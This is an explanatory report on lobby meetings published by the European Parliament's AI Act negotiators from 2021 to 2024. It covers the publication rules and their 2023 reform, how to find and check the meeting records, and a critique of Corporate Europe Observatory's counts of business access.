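# The published lobby meetings of the European Parliament's AI Act negotiators, 2021–2024

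## Which MEPs had to publish lobby meetings on the AI Act, and by when

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, permits a wide range of "high-risk" uses under conditions, and sets separate requirements for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can be used for many tasks. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then had to agree on a text, which they did in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

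While Parliament worked on the AI Act, its internal rules required the members (MEPs) leading the work to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. These records, with one entry per meeting, became the main public evidence of who had access to Parliament's negotiators. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, used them to argue that businesses, especially large technology companies, had the most access. To judge such a count, readers first need to know which MEPs had to publish their meetings and by when, because an MEP with an empty list may have broken the rule or may never have been subject to it.

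### From proposal to final vote

A bill in Parliament normally goes to one committee, which appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiation. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the bill and negotiate for them. The AI Act departed from this pattern because several committees wanted it. Parliament referred the proposal to the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) on 8 June 2021. IMCO's minutes (European Parliament, 2021) show that the Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs Committee (LIBE) asked for a joint procedure, and that the committees for legal affairs (JURI) and industry (ITRE) each challenged IMCO's lead. The chairs of the political groups ended the dispute on 1 December 2021 by splitting the lead between IMCO and LIBE, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021).

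The co-rapporteurs were Brando Benifei for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache for LIBE, the two lead committees. The committees held their first joint discussion on 25 January 2022, the date announced in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), and the co-rapporteurs issued their draft report in April. After amendments and negotiations, the committees adopted the report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*.

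The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of an EU law, began the same evening (Agence Europe, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric*). More sessions followed in July, September and October. The institutions reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December (Gibson Dunn, *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act*, 2023). IMCO and LIBE voted on the negotiated text on 13 February 2024 (Eunews, 2024), and the plenary passed it on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions (Morrison Foerster, *EU AI Act*, 2024).

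### The fourteen negotiators

Two co-rapporteurs and twelve shadow rapporteurs negotiated the Act for Parliament. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021) lists all fourteen with their political groups. Parliament's research service published the page and last updated it in September 2024.

| MEP | Political group | Lead committee | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei | Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | IMCO | Co-rapporteur |
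| Dragoș Tudorache | Renew Europe | LIBE | Co-rapporteur |
| Deirdre Clune | European People's Party (EPP) | IMCO | Shadow rapporteur |
| Axel Voss | EPP | LIBE (inferred) | Shadow rapporteur; also rapporteur for JURI's opinion |
| Petar Vitanov | S&D | LIBE | Shadow rapporteur |
| Svenja Hahn | Renew Europe | IMCO | Shadow rapporteur |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA | IMCO | Shadow rapporteur |
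| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens/EFA | LIBE (inferred) | Shadow rapporteur |
| Kosma Złotowski | European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | IMCO | Shadow rapporteur |
| Rob Rooken | ECR | LIBE (inferred) | Shadow rapporteur |
| Kateřina Konečná | The Left | IMCO | Shadow rapporteur |
| Cornelia Ernst | The Left | LIBE (inferred) | Shadow rapporteur |
| Jean-Lin Lacapelle | Identity and Democracy (ID) | IMCO or LIBE | Shadow rapporteur |
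| Jaak Madison | ID | IMCO or LIBE | Shadow rapporteur |

Madiega does not identify each shadow rapporteur's committee. The IMCO entries come from an early briefing, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, which dates from the months when IMCO was solely responsible for the bill. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), the Swedish version of the minutes of a joint hearing, places Vitanov in LIBE. The remaining LIBE entries are inferred from the fact that seven groups had two negotiators each, apparently one per committee. That pattern also suggests that the list of fourteen is complete.

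The early briefing lists only Benifei and five shadow rapporteurs, so anyone who starts from it will miss the other eight. Ernst, Rooken and Madison are easy to overlook for this reason. Parltrack, an independent project that collects European Parliament records, shows Rooken and Madison as shadows in *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *1 Shadow reports of Jaak MADISON related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

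Besides these fourteen, committee chairs had to publish their meetings on the AI Act report. These included Juan Fernando López Aguilar, who chaired LIBE, and the chair of IMCO.

### What the 2019 rule required

On 31 January 2019, Parliament voted 496 to 114, with 33 abstentions, to adopt the duty to publish lobby meetings. For most of the AI Act's passage, this duty was in Rule 11(3) of the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023). Under that rule, ordinary members "should" publish their scheduled meetings with interest representatives online, while rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs "shall, for each report," publish them.

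"Should" expresses a recommendation, while "shall" expresses an obligation. Parliament's summary of the decision, *EP Rules of Procedure*, blurs this distinction by stating that members in general "will have to" publish, which overstates the rule. Many MEPs did not follow the recommendation. Pearson (2022) reported in *Transparency International EU finds patchy publication of lobby meetings among MEPs* that just over half used the publication system at all between June 2019 and July 2022.

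Parliament had little means of enforcing the obligation to publish. Its rule on penalties covered serious breaches of Rule 10, on members' conduct. For other breaches, it allowed a penalty only where another rule or an internal decision provided for one, and Rule 11, which set out the obligation, contained no such provision. Some of the AI Act's negotiators published late or not at all.

The phrase "for each report" limits the duty to files on which the MEP had a relevant role. A shadow rapporteur on the AI Act had to publish meetings about the AI Act, but publishing a meeting with the same company about another bill was only recommended. In practice, the MEP decided which file a meeting was about.

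The phrase also excludes some early meetings. An MEP who met a company about the proposal in the summer of 2021 and became a shadow rapporteur the following winter did not have to publish that meeting, because the MEP had no role on the report at the time and Rule 11 did not apply retroactively. This affects LIBE more than IMCO. IMCO had a provisional rapporteur and shadows while the committees were still arguing over the lead, whereas LIBE gained its share of the lead more than seven months after the Commission's proposal. If a LIBE negotiator's list starts in 2022, that is therefore not evidence that the negotiator withheld earlier meetings.

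The rule covered only "scheduled meetings", so MEPs did not have to publish unplanned phone calls or conversations at receptions, nor emails and position papers. It did not mention assistants either, so a lobbyist could meet the staff member drafting an MEP's amendments without anyone having to record it. Public hearings would not normally appear in an MEP's meeting list. The committee minutes record the joint hearing of 21 March 2022, where the speakers included Lukas Klingholz of Bitkom, the German digital industry association, and Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi.

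"Interest representative" is Parliament's term for a lobbyist of any kind, from a company to a campaign group. Rule 11 defined the term to cover any organisation within the scope of the Transparency Register, the EU's public register of lobbyists, so negotiators also had to publish meetings with lobbyists who should have registered but had not. Companies' own lobbyists and trade associations together make up more than half of the register's entries, and NGOs over a quarter, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), so a list of meetings drawn evenly from the register would lean towards business. Before November 2023, negotiators did not have to publish meetings with non-EU embassies about the AI Act.

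### Rapporteurs for committee opinions

Five other committees gave opinions on the AI Act. Their rapporteurs were Eva Maydell (EPP) for ITRE, Marcel Kolaja (Greens/EFA) for culture, Susana Solís Pérez (Renew) for environment, Josianne Cutajar (S&D) for transport, and Voss for JURI. Lobbyists had reason to meet them because committees can use opinions to propose amendments to the main report.

The wording of the 2019 rule suggests that it did not cover rapporteurs for opinions. The duty applied "for each report", and Parliament's rules treat reports and opinions as separate kinds of document. The title page of the committees' report on the AI Act lists Benifei and Tudorache as rapporteurs and Maydell under a separate heading, "rapporteurs for the opinions" (European Parliament, 2023). The 2023 reform supports the same reading, because Parliament wrote "report or opinion" where it wanted to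 include both.

The narrower reading fits the text better, but it is not certain, because these MEPs do carry the title of rapporteur and the report they contributed to was arguably the report in question. On the narrower reading, Maydell, Kolaja, Solís Pérez and Cutajar were free to choose whether to publish their meetings. Voss had to publish his on either reading because he was a shadow rapporteur.

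### The deadlines, applied to the AI Act

Rule 11 set no deadline for publishing meetings, but Parliament set one in a Q&A for members, which is reproduced in Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on Methodology and Disclaimer*. Members had to publish their meetings before the committee vote, and meetings held after that before the plenary vote. If a meeting was too close to a vote to be published beforehand, the MEP had until the end of the following week.

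| Date of the meeting | Who had to publish | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| From appointment to 11 May 2023 | Co-rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs, committee chairs | Before the committee vote on 11 May 2023 |
| After that vote, up to 14 June 2023 | Co-rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs, committee chairs | Before the plenary vote on 14 June 2023 |
| After that vote, up to 31 October 2023 | Co-rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs, committee chairs | Unclear |
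| 1 November 2023 to 13 March 2024 | All MEPs | None in the text of the new rule |

With the extra time, an MEP who held a lobby meeting on 10 May 2023, the day before the committee vote, had until the end of the week beginning 15 May to publish it. For a meeting on 12 June, the deadline was the end of the week beginning 19 June.

Under these limits, a co-rapporteur who met a company on the day of the first joint discussion, in January 2022, could wait more than fifteen months to publish the meeting and still comply. By then the draft report was a year old and the committees had finished amending it. The rule did not guarantee that the public could see who was lobbying while the committees could still change the text. A gap of months between a meeting and its publication also does not by itself show a breach.

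The deadline for publishing meetings held during the trilogues is less clear, because Parliament's guidance was written for one committee vote followed by one plenary vote, and the AI Act had two of each. On a natural reading, MEPs had to publish a July 2023 meeting before the next votes on the file, in February and March 2024. An MEP could also have argued that the duty ended in June 2023, when Parliament adopted its position on the basis of the report. The rule then changed before the negotiations ended.

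### The reform of September 2023

Parliament rewrote its integrity rules in response to "Qatargate", a corruption scandal involving several MEPs that broke in late 2022. The changes passed on 13 September 2023 by 505 votes to 93, with 52 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. Most of them took effect on 1 November 2023, and the full text is in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure with a view to strengthening integrity* (2023).

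The reform deleted Rule 11(3) and added a new Article 5a to the members' code of conduct. Every MEP, whatever their role, must now publish scheduled meetings about parliamentary business with interest representatives or representatives of non-EU public authorities, including embassies. The duty also applies when an assistant attends on the MEP's behalf. Unscheduled contacts are still exempt. An MEP may keep a meeting confidential for compelling reasons, and must do so if disclosure would endanger someone, but in either case has to declare the meeting to Parliament's President.

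Enforcement also became stricter. The President can ask an MEP to correct the record within 15 days and can impose a penalty if the MEP refuses.

Article 5b also requires rapporteurs to annex to their report or opinion a list of everyone who gave them input. This list was voluntary under the old code. The change came too late to apply to the AI Act report, which Parliament had tabled on 22 May 2023.

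Under the decision's transitional arrangement, members' declarations of interests stayed valid until the end of 2023. The decision had no such arrangement for unpublished meetings held under the old rule, so it is unclear from the text alone whether an MEP still had to publish a trilogue meeting from July or September 2023.

Nearly 35 months passed between the Commission's proposal and the final plenary vote on the AI Act, and the 2019 rule applied for just over 30 of them. This period included the drafting, the amendments, both votes on Parliament's position and the trilogues from June to October. The new rule, which applied from 1 November 2023, covered the last weeks of bargaining before the December deal and the approval votes of early 2024. The change was modest for the fourteen negotiators, who already had to publish their meetings on the file. For all other MEPs, publication went from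 recommended to required, so a rise in AI-related records after that date could reflect the new rule rather than more lobbying.

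## Finding the negotiators' meeting lists and checking them for gaps

Parliament publishes MEPs' meeting records on each MEP's profile page, on a search page that covers all MEPs, and in the Legislative Observatory, its public database of laws and their progress. Outside groups keep copies, one of which is easier to use than Parliament's own site for 2021 to 2024. No single source is certain to include every AI Act meeting that the fourteen negotiators published, so checking more than one is safer.

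### Where to look

An MEP's profile page is the obvious place to start, because the duty to publish fell on individual MEPs. The page lists all the meetings the MEP has declared, so the reader has to pick out those on the AI Act. Benifei and Voss were still MEPs in 2026, so their records continue long after the law passed. Entries dated after the final plenary vote of 13 March 2024 do not belong in a list of meetings from the original negotiation, even if their subject is "AI Act".

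Parliament's search page covers all MEPs at once and lets users download the results. It was still working in June 2026, when MP of the Week, an independent site that tracks MEPs' disclosures, was using it every week. According to the site's *Methodology & caveats*, each download contains at most 1,000 records, so anyone who needs more has to split the search by date.

The AI Act's procedure number is 2021/0106(COD), where COD marks a law that Parliament and the Council adopt together. The European Parliament warns on its search page that searching by procedure number will usually miss meetings from before March 2022, when the data format changed. That period covers most of the first year after the Commission's proposal, including the committees' dispute over which would lead and their first joint discussion. Parliament suggests a free-text search instead. For a single negotiator, it is safer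 still to search by name and read every subject line from April 2021 to March 2024.

The Legislative Observatory's file on 2021/0106(COD) is also still online, and Parliament says these files include the meetings MEPs have declared on each law. The file presumably includes only meetings recorded with the procedure number. If so, it has the same gap before March 2022, and any meetings it lists are a minimum.

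Parltrack supplied the data for the best-known AI Act counts, but its public downloads are a poor source for meetings. According to Parltrack's description, its dataset on MEPs' activities has fields for speeches, reports, questions and motions, but none for lobby meetings. Parltrack's *Playing with the data locally* (2020) explains how to download the compressed files and query them in Python, which requires some programming knowledge and, for the full collection at that time, about 13 gigabytes of memory. The site is more useful for confirming who did what on the file. For example, Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists the committee report and 361 amendments.

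The meeting data came from a separate scrape, an automated copy of all the meeting records online on 16 January 2023. Parltrack made it for Corporate Europe Observatory, and it contained 35,287 meetings on all subjects. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), Corporate Europe Observatory's report on lobbying over the AI Act, links to the data. The scrape was made before the committee vote and the trilogues, so it cannot provide a full list of any negotiator's meetings.

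Most readers will find it easiest to use Integrity Watch EU's *Parliament meetings*, a database that Transparency International EU runs. It covers meetings published since July 2019 and has a separate view for the 2019–2024 term, which leaves out re-elected MEPs' later meetings. Each row gives the date, MEP, political group, country, committee, MEP's role, subject and lobbyist. Anyone who wants to run statistics can instead download the dataset behind Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe*, which also starts in 2019.

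### What a record contains

A full record on Parliament's site gives the MEP's name, the date and place of the meeting, the capacity in which the MEP held it, the subject, and the organisation. It may also give a committee and a procedure number. Transparency International EU's *SME Europe meetings* (2025) reproduces three of Voss's entries on AI from the period, all with SME Europe, an association for small and medium-sized businesses:

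| Date | Capacity | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2021 | Member | General | Artificial Intelligence |
| 14 December 2021 | Member | General | AI in the Health Sector |
| 7 September 2022 | Shadow rapporteur | LIBE | AI Act |

The September 2022 entry is the only one that clearly falls under the duty to publish. It also supports the inference that Voss worked on the AI Act for LIBE. Voss declared the two 2021 meetings as an ordinary member, which suggests that publishing them was voluntary. A reader who filters for shadow rapporteurs will miss both, although the first took place two months after the Commission proposed the Act and may well have been about it. The second, on AI in health, could have concerned the Act, another health or data law, or no legislation at all.

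The subject line is free text, and it is normally all the public learns about what was discussed. One record can also name several organisations. An April 2020 entry in Voss's list, on artificial intelligence, names SME Europe, the Center for Data Innovation and the Brussels office of CLAIRE, so anyone counting meetings has to decide whether to count it as one or three.

No total of AI Act meetings or ranking of visitors is available for Benifei, Tudorache, Voss, Hahn, Lagodinsky or van Sparrentak. MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026) counts 199 published meetings for Benifei, including one with OpenAI about the AI Act's code of practice, but all of them took place after July 2024, when the law was already finished.

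### Why searches miss records

Benifei's later list still shows how one MEP's office fills in the form. The subject of a March 2025 meeting with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo is "Implementation IA Act", with the Italian abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Four more entries from that month have only "IA" as their subject. A search for "AI Act" would find none of the five, and none has a procedure number. Negotiators on the AI Act came from several countries, so a search for their meetings needs the term in several languages.

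Organisations' names vary just as much. Benifei's list gives the American diplomatic mission to the EU three different names. It lists the consumer organisation BEUC, one of the most frequent visitors on AI in the 2023 scrape, under its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. Meta, formerly Facebook, appears as "Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries". Someone who counts each name as a separate organisation will understate how often the most active lobbyists got meetings.

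These habits extend beyond one office. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025), an analysis for Transparency International EU, found that MEPs still typed in the organisation's name for around half of their meetings, when they could have selected it from the Transparency Register. Transparency International itself was listed under three names. Typed names also make it harder to spot lobbyists who are not in the register. The subjects given for meetings can be equally unhelpful, with "exchange of views" among the most common.

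Searching by procedure number returns few false matches, but it misses every meeting for which the MEP left the number out. A text search finds more of the real meetings, but it also returns meetings about other AI laws or AI in general. The true number of published AI Act meetings will usually lie between the two results, so it is sensible to run both searches and report both.

### Late and empty lists

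Some records were missing because the MEP had not published them. According to Schyns, some MEPs who had a duty to publish did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. The report does not name these MEPs or give their number. Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, the shadow rapporteurs for Identity and Democracy, had published no meetings even after the organisation approached them. Nobody else in their political group had published a meeting on AI either, which Schyns found "highly doubtful".

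Parltrack scraped the data almost four months before the committee vote of 11 May 2023, and negotiators had until that vote to publish their meetings. Schyns mentions the obligation but not the deadline, so a reader could easily conclude that the two MEPs had broken the rule. The evidence from January 2023 does not establish that they, or the colleagues who published after a reminder, had done so.

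Schyns's suspicion is still reasonable. By January 2023 the committees had been working on the law together for a year, and MEPs had tabled thousands of amendments. Few lobbyists may have asked to see Lacapelle or Madison, but it is less likely that nobody met any member of the group about AI. Most of those members, though, did not have to publish their meetings. Porche similarly concludes that some of the 88 MEPs who declared no meetings in the first year of the current term may have met no lobbyists, but that it is more plausible they had meetings and did not declare them.

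It is unclear whether Lacapelle or Madison published anything later. The 2019–2024 view of Integrity Watch EU is the quickest place to check. If it shows AI Act meetings from before 16 January 2023 for either MEP, that MEP published them after the scrape. If it shows none, the MEP either breached the publication rule or had no scheduled meetings to publish, and the records alone don't show which.

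The reminders also make the lists harder to compare. Negotiators who responded to Corporate Europe Observatory had fuller lists at that point than they would otherwise have had, while MEPs it did not contact had no such prompt. Schyns does not say whether the records added in response went online before or after the scrape, so some of them may be missing from the data.

### Meetings with assistants

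The 2019 rule did not mention assistants, so a negotiator could publish every scheduled meeting on time and still have a list that leaves out much of the lobbying. An assistant whom Schyns interviewed said that successful lobbyists "realise that it is more productive to meet with the assistant", since assistants and political advisers do the drafting. The assistant gave Microsoft as an example of a company with a team and an office close to Parliament. Regular meetings give such a company a connection before a law like the AI Act arrives.

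This is one anonymous account, and it does not show how many such meetings took place. But it fits the way the work was organised. Fourteen MEPs could not have handled thousands of amendments without their staff, and a lobbyist who wanted a particular wording had good reason to talk to the staff drafting it.

Parliament's search page now labels staff meetings, but MEPs have only had to declare them since November 2023, weeks before the deal on the AI Act. Porche reports that MEPs published over 30,000 meetings in the first year of the current term, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous term, and attributes the rise largely to the new rule. Much of the rise presumably comes from ordinary MEPs, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many assistants' meetings are missing from the AI Act lists.

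### Testing a list

Transparency International EU found compliance with the 2019 rule difficult to track because the information is on separate websites that are hard to link. A reader checking one negotiator has to find the date of the MEP's appointment, the dates of the votes and the list of meetings, and combine them by hand. They would have to repeat this for every law and every shadow rapporteur to check the whole Parliament.

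The records include the date of each meeting but not the date the MEP published it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the records whether a meeting from June 2022 went online that week or two years later.

Comparing copies made on different days can help show when a meeting was published. If Integrity Watch EU now lists an October 2022 meeting that is absent from the January 2023 scrape, the MEP probably published it after 16 January. To show that it was published late, a reader would also need a copy from around the committee vote in May. Transparency International EU stopped its own collection on 12 September 2022 and warned that MEPs could still add older meetings afterwards. MP of the Week points out that MEPs can also edit or delete records, so a meeting that appears only in an old copy is not necessarily an error.

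Checking for empty months also helps. Schyns describes intense debate and lobbying in Parliament in the autumn of 2022. If a negotiator lists no meetings for that period while colleagues on the same committee list many, the negotiator's list is probably incomplete. The comparison works best between MEPs from groups of similar size, since lobbyists had more reason to meet MEPs whose groups had more votes.

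Documents from other institutions can reveal contacts that MEPs did not record. Commission minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Facebook told a commissioner's staff in October 2021 that it was in touch with MEPs about the AI Act. The minutes quoted by Schyns do not name the MEPs, and most of the eventual negotiators did not yet have to publish their meetings. Public events are also worth checking. In April 2022 Benifei and Voss both took part in a Politico summit sponsored by Google, where a Google vice-president argued against applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose models. Appearing at a conference does not obviously count as a scheduled meeting with a lobbyist, and an MEP could leave it off the list without breaking the rule.

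## Counting the meetings: how Corporate Europe Observatory measured business access

Corporate Europe Observatory counted MEPs' meetings on AI twice, both times with data from Parltrack. Schyns published the first count in February 2023. The second appeared late that year in *Byte by byte*, the group's report on lobbying up to and during the trilogues. Both counts cover every MEP who had published a meeting on AI, whether or not that MEP worked on the law. Neither gives a separate figure for the fourteen negotiators, so the results describe business access to Parliament as a whole.

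Much of the public record comes from MEPs other than the AI Act's negotiators. *The Elephant in the Room* (Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson, 2022) ranks the fifteen MEPs who had published the most meetings on all subjects by June 2022, and none of the negotiators is on the list.

### From scrape to percentage

Corporate Europe Observatory searched two fields, "title" and "related", in each of Parltrack's scrapes to find the records about AI. The title is the meeting's subject line, and "related" presumably holds the law or file the MEP linked to the meeting. It selected a record if either field mentioned AI, artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. In the first count, it also selected records that mentioned AIDA, Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence.

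The researchers then used public information to sort the lobbyists into companies (which they labelled "industry"), trade associations, public bodies, academia and research, and civil society. They left the type blank where they found no information. The business share is the number of meetings with companies and trade associations divided by the number of AI meetings.

Another researcher could repeat this count fairly easily, but the result depends heavily on how MEPs labelled their meetings. The rule includes Voss's meeting on "AI in the Health Sector" as well as his meeting on the "AI Act", but it leaves out a meeting labelled "exchange of views", even if the AI Act was the only topic discussed.

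Some of the coding is also unclear. In the first count, the numbers for each type, including the blanks, add up to the total number of meetings, so each counted meeting has one type. Schyns does not explain how that type was chosen for records that name several organisations, such as Voss's from April 2020. Lobbying consultancies also have no type of their own, and a consultancy's meeting on behalf of Google would presumably not appear under Google's name.

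### The first count

Of the 35,287 meetings in the January 2023 scrape, Schyns identified 1,012, or 2.9%, as meetings on AI, with 551 different lobbyists.

| Type of lobbyist | Meetings | Share of AI meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public bodies and governments | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% |
| Academia, think tanks and research institutes | 127 | 13% |
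| Unclassified | 36 | 4% |

Companies and trade associations together had 565 meetings, or 56% of the meetings on AI, although Schyns describes this as 56% of "all MEP meetings".

Most of the 551 lobbyists had one meeting or a few. These ten had the most:

| Lobbyist | Meetings on AI |
|---|---|
| Google | 28 |
| BEUC (consumer organisation) | 18 |
| Microsoft | 14 |
| Siemens | 12 |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | 11 |
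| Meta | 10 |
| Bosch | 9 |
| Huawei | 9 |
| AlgorithmWatch (civil society) | 9 |
| DOT Europe (internet companies' association) | 9 |

Google is well ahead in the top ten, which also includes three civil society organisations, BEUC, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch. Those three had 38 meetings between them, or 29% of all those with civil society. The seven business lobbyists had 91, only 16% of the business total. Civil society's access was concentrated in a few well-known groups, while business also had many companies and associations with one or two meetings each, so the ranking alone makes the two sides look more evenly matched than they were.

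### Which meetings belong in the total

The 56% depends on a choice of denominator. Corporate Europe Observatory divided by all AI meetings, including those with public bodies and those with lobbyists it could not classify. Other choices give very different results from the same data:

| Meetings in the denominator | Calculation | Business share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI meetings | 565 / 1,012 | 56% |
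| All except unclassified | 565 / 976 | 58% |
| All except unclassified and public bodies | 565 / 822 | 69% |
| Business and civil society only | 565 / 695 | 81% |

The 69% figure is probably better for showing which private interests got access, because a meeting with a ministry or public agency does not show whether the MEP also listened to consumer groups. Counting public bodies is also defensible, since governments lobby too. In September 2022, for example, the United States government sent the Council's presidency a paper objecting to parts of the AI Act, including the proposed duties for general-purpose AI. All four percentages are correct if quoted with their denominators.

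The business share also depends on how think tanks are classified. Schyns grouped them with academia, although her own report criticises the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, for taking money from large technology companies. *Methodik zu den Zahlen und Daten im EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (2024), by the German campaign group LobbyControl, counts think tanks, consultancies and law firms as business. Counting think tanks as business would have raised the share in Corporate Europe Observatory's first count from 56% to at most 68%. The upper figure assumes moving the whole academic category, which also includes universities.

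### Business access and Big Tech access

Corporate Europe Observatory used the business share in reports about the power of Big Tech, so readers can easily mistake it for Big Tech's share. Google, Microsoft and Meta had 52 AI meetings between them, which is 5% of the total and 9% of the meetings with business. Amazon and Apple are not in the top ten, so neither can have had more than nine, and all five companies together had at most 70 meetings, or 7% of the total.

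Large technology companies also lobby through associations, so their direct meetings understate their reach. They sit on DOT Europe's board, for example. *Deep Pockets, Open Doors*, a Transparency International EU report (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021), found that the five companies had declared membership of 66 organisations, 53% of which had at least two of the five as members. But even if every trade association meeting in the first count were attributed to Big Tech, the total would be at most 244 meetings, or 24%.

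The 56% counts any AI meeting between a trade association and an MEP equally, although trade associations disagreed with one another. In September 2022 BSA, a software association that Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the proposed rules on general-purpose AI. According to Schyns, large technology companies asked smaller firms to sign it. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small digital companies, advised its members not to sign. Exempting the makers of general-purpose AI would have left the firms that build on it with the costs of compliance.

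Siemens and Bosch, both in the top ten, are industrial manufacturers whose interests in the AI Act may differ from Google's. The counts support the claim that business had more published meetings than civil society. They support a narrower claim about Big Tech, that Google had more AI meetings than any other lobbyist and that Microsoft and Meta were among the most frequent visitors.

### Differences between political groups

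Schyns also found a clear divide between the political groups. The EPP and Renew accounted for 61% of meetings with industry and 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and The Left had 13% of the industry meetings and nearly half of the civil society ones. The Socialists and Democrats were more balanced.

These percentages show how each type of lobbyist's meetings were spread across the groups. The 13% is therefore the Greens' and The Left's share of all industry meetings, not the share of their own meetings that they held with industry. If "industry" here means companies alone, the EPP and Renew had about 239 meetings with companies and 30 with civil society, or eight to one. The Greens and The Left had about 51 with companies and somewhat over 60 with civil society.

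The groups also differed greatly in how much they published. Teixeira and colleagues calculated that Greens/EFA members published an average of 111.8 meetings each, on all subjects, between July 2019 and June 2022. The average was 60.8 in Renew, 27.2 in the EPP and 2.5 in Identity and Democracy. Greens/EFA members, who published the most, often met civil society. If the EPP's unpublished meetings resembled its published ones, the true business share was higher than 56%.

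The reasons the groups' meetings differed are harder to establish. The EPP's size and its seats on important committees would attract lobbyists. In The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*, Kergueno argued that these factors do not fully explain the EPP's contacts with Big Tech, because the Socialists and Democrats are also a large group and meet these companies less often. He was discussing the Parliament elected in 2024, but the 2023 figures are consistent with his argument.

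### The second count

Parltrack's scrape of 12 October 2023 contained 51,846 meetings, of which 12,924 took place in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 277 of the 2023 meetings were on AI, and 185 of those (66.8%) were with companies or trade associations. The organisation gives this share as "two-thirds" in the report and as 66% elsewhere. About one meeting in ten was with civil society.

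Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament adopted its position in June. March was the busiest month, with 67. The American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US companies, had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. OpenAI, which had not been among the most frequent visitors before, had seven in the year as a whole. The count of 52 meetings after the June vote is a minimum, since MEPs may not yet have published all their meetings from the summer and early autumn.

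The report includes one negotiator's account of such meetings. Kim van Sparrentak, a shadow rapporteur for the Greens, said that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that members of Microsoft's ethics team argued for voluntary commitments. But Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't say how many of the 277 meetings were with van Sparrentak or any other negotiator.

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted AI meetings held by commissioners, their cabinets and other senior Commission officials in 2023. Of 97 meetings, 84 (86.6%) were with business, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. This percentage often appears next to the one for MEPs, but the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the institutions, because the MEP count had a category for meetings with public bodies and the Commission total contains none. In March 2024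 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner organisations gave a lower figure of 78% for the Commission in 2023, without explaining the change.

### Meetings on AI or on the AI Act?

Corporate Europe Observatory's results have circulated as counts of lobbying on the AI Act. The trade site PYMNTS republished a text by the organisation that refers to "at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the AI Act". The number is correct, but it covers business meetings on AI in general, including any that qualified only because they mentioned AIDA.

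The records also start too early, in July 2019. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, so about half of the period covered by the first count came before there was a bill. Some of the early meetings were probably about the coming law, since the Commission had set out options for regulating AI in February 2020, but others may have been about research funding or AI in medicine. Schyns does not break the 1,012 meetings down by date, so the number about the AI Act is unknown. "At least" is unjustified because the true figure could be lower than 565, though it could also be higher if enough MEPs described their AI Act meetings in vague terms.

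Corporate Europe Observatory's press release *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* repeats this error with the second count. It applies the 66% to meetings "on the AI Act", although the report counted meetings on AI. The error is probably smaller here, because by 2023 the AI Act was Parliament's main work on AI.

### Did the business share rise?

Corporate Europe Observatory presents the two-thirds share in 2023 as an increase from 56% in 2019–2022. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article by the organisation's researcher Bram Vranken, repeats the comparison. The two sets of meetings differ in several ways:

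| | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1 January to 12 October 2023 |
| Published meetings on all subjects | 35,287 | 12,924 |
| Meetings on AI | 1,012 (2.9%) | 277 (2.1%) |
| Meetings with business | 565 (55.8%) | 185 (66.8%) |
| Meetings with civil society | 130 (12.8%) | About one in ten |
| AIDA mention enough to qualify | Yes | Not in the published rule |

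AIDA finished its work in spring 2022, so the missing clause would have made little difference to the count of meetings held in 2023. But it affects the comparison with 2019–2022 because the earlier set includes AIDA meetings and the later one has few or none. If AIDA's members mostly met academics and public bodies, those meetings lowered the business share for the earlier period and made the later rise look larger.

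To remove this problem, Corporate Europe Observatory would have had to select the 2019–2022 meetings again under the second rule. It does not say that it did, and most likely it reused its old result, since its figures for the earlier period, 56% business and 13% civil society, are the same as in February. The October scrape contained 38,922 meetings from before 2023, at least 3,635 more than the January scrape. A new count would have started from this larger set, and it would be a coincidence if both percentages had stayed the same.

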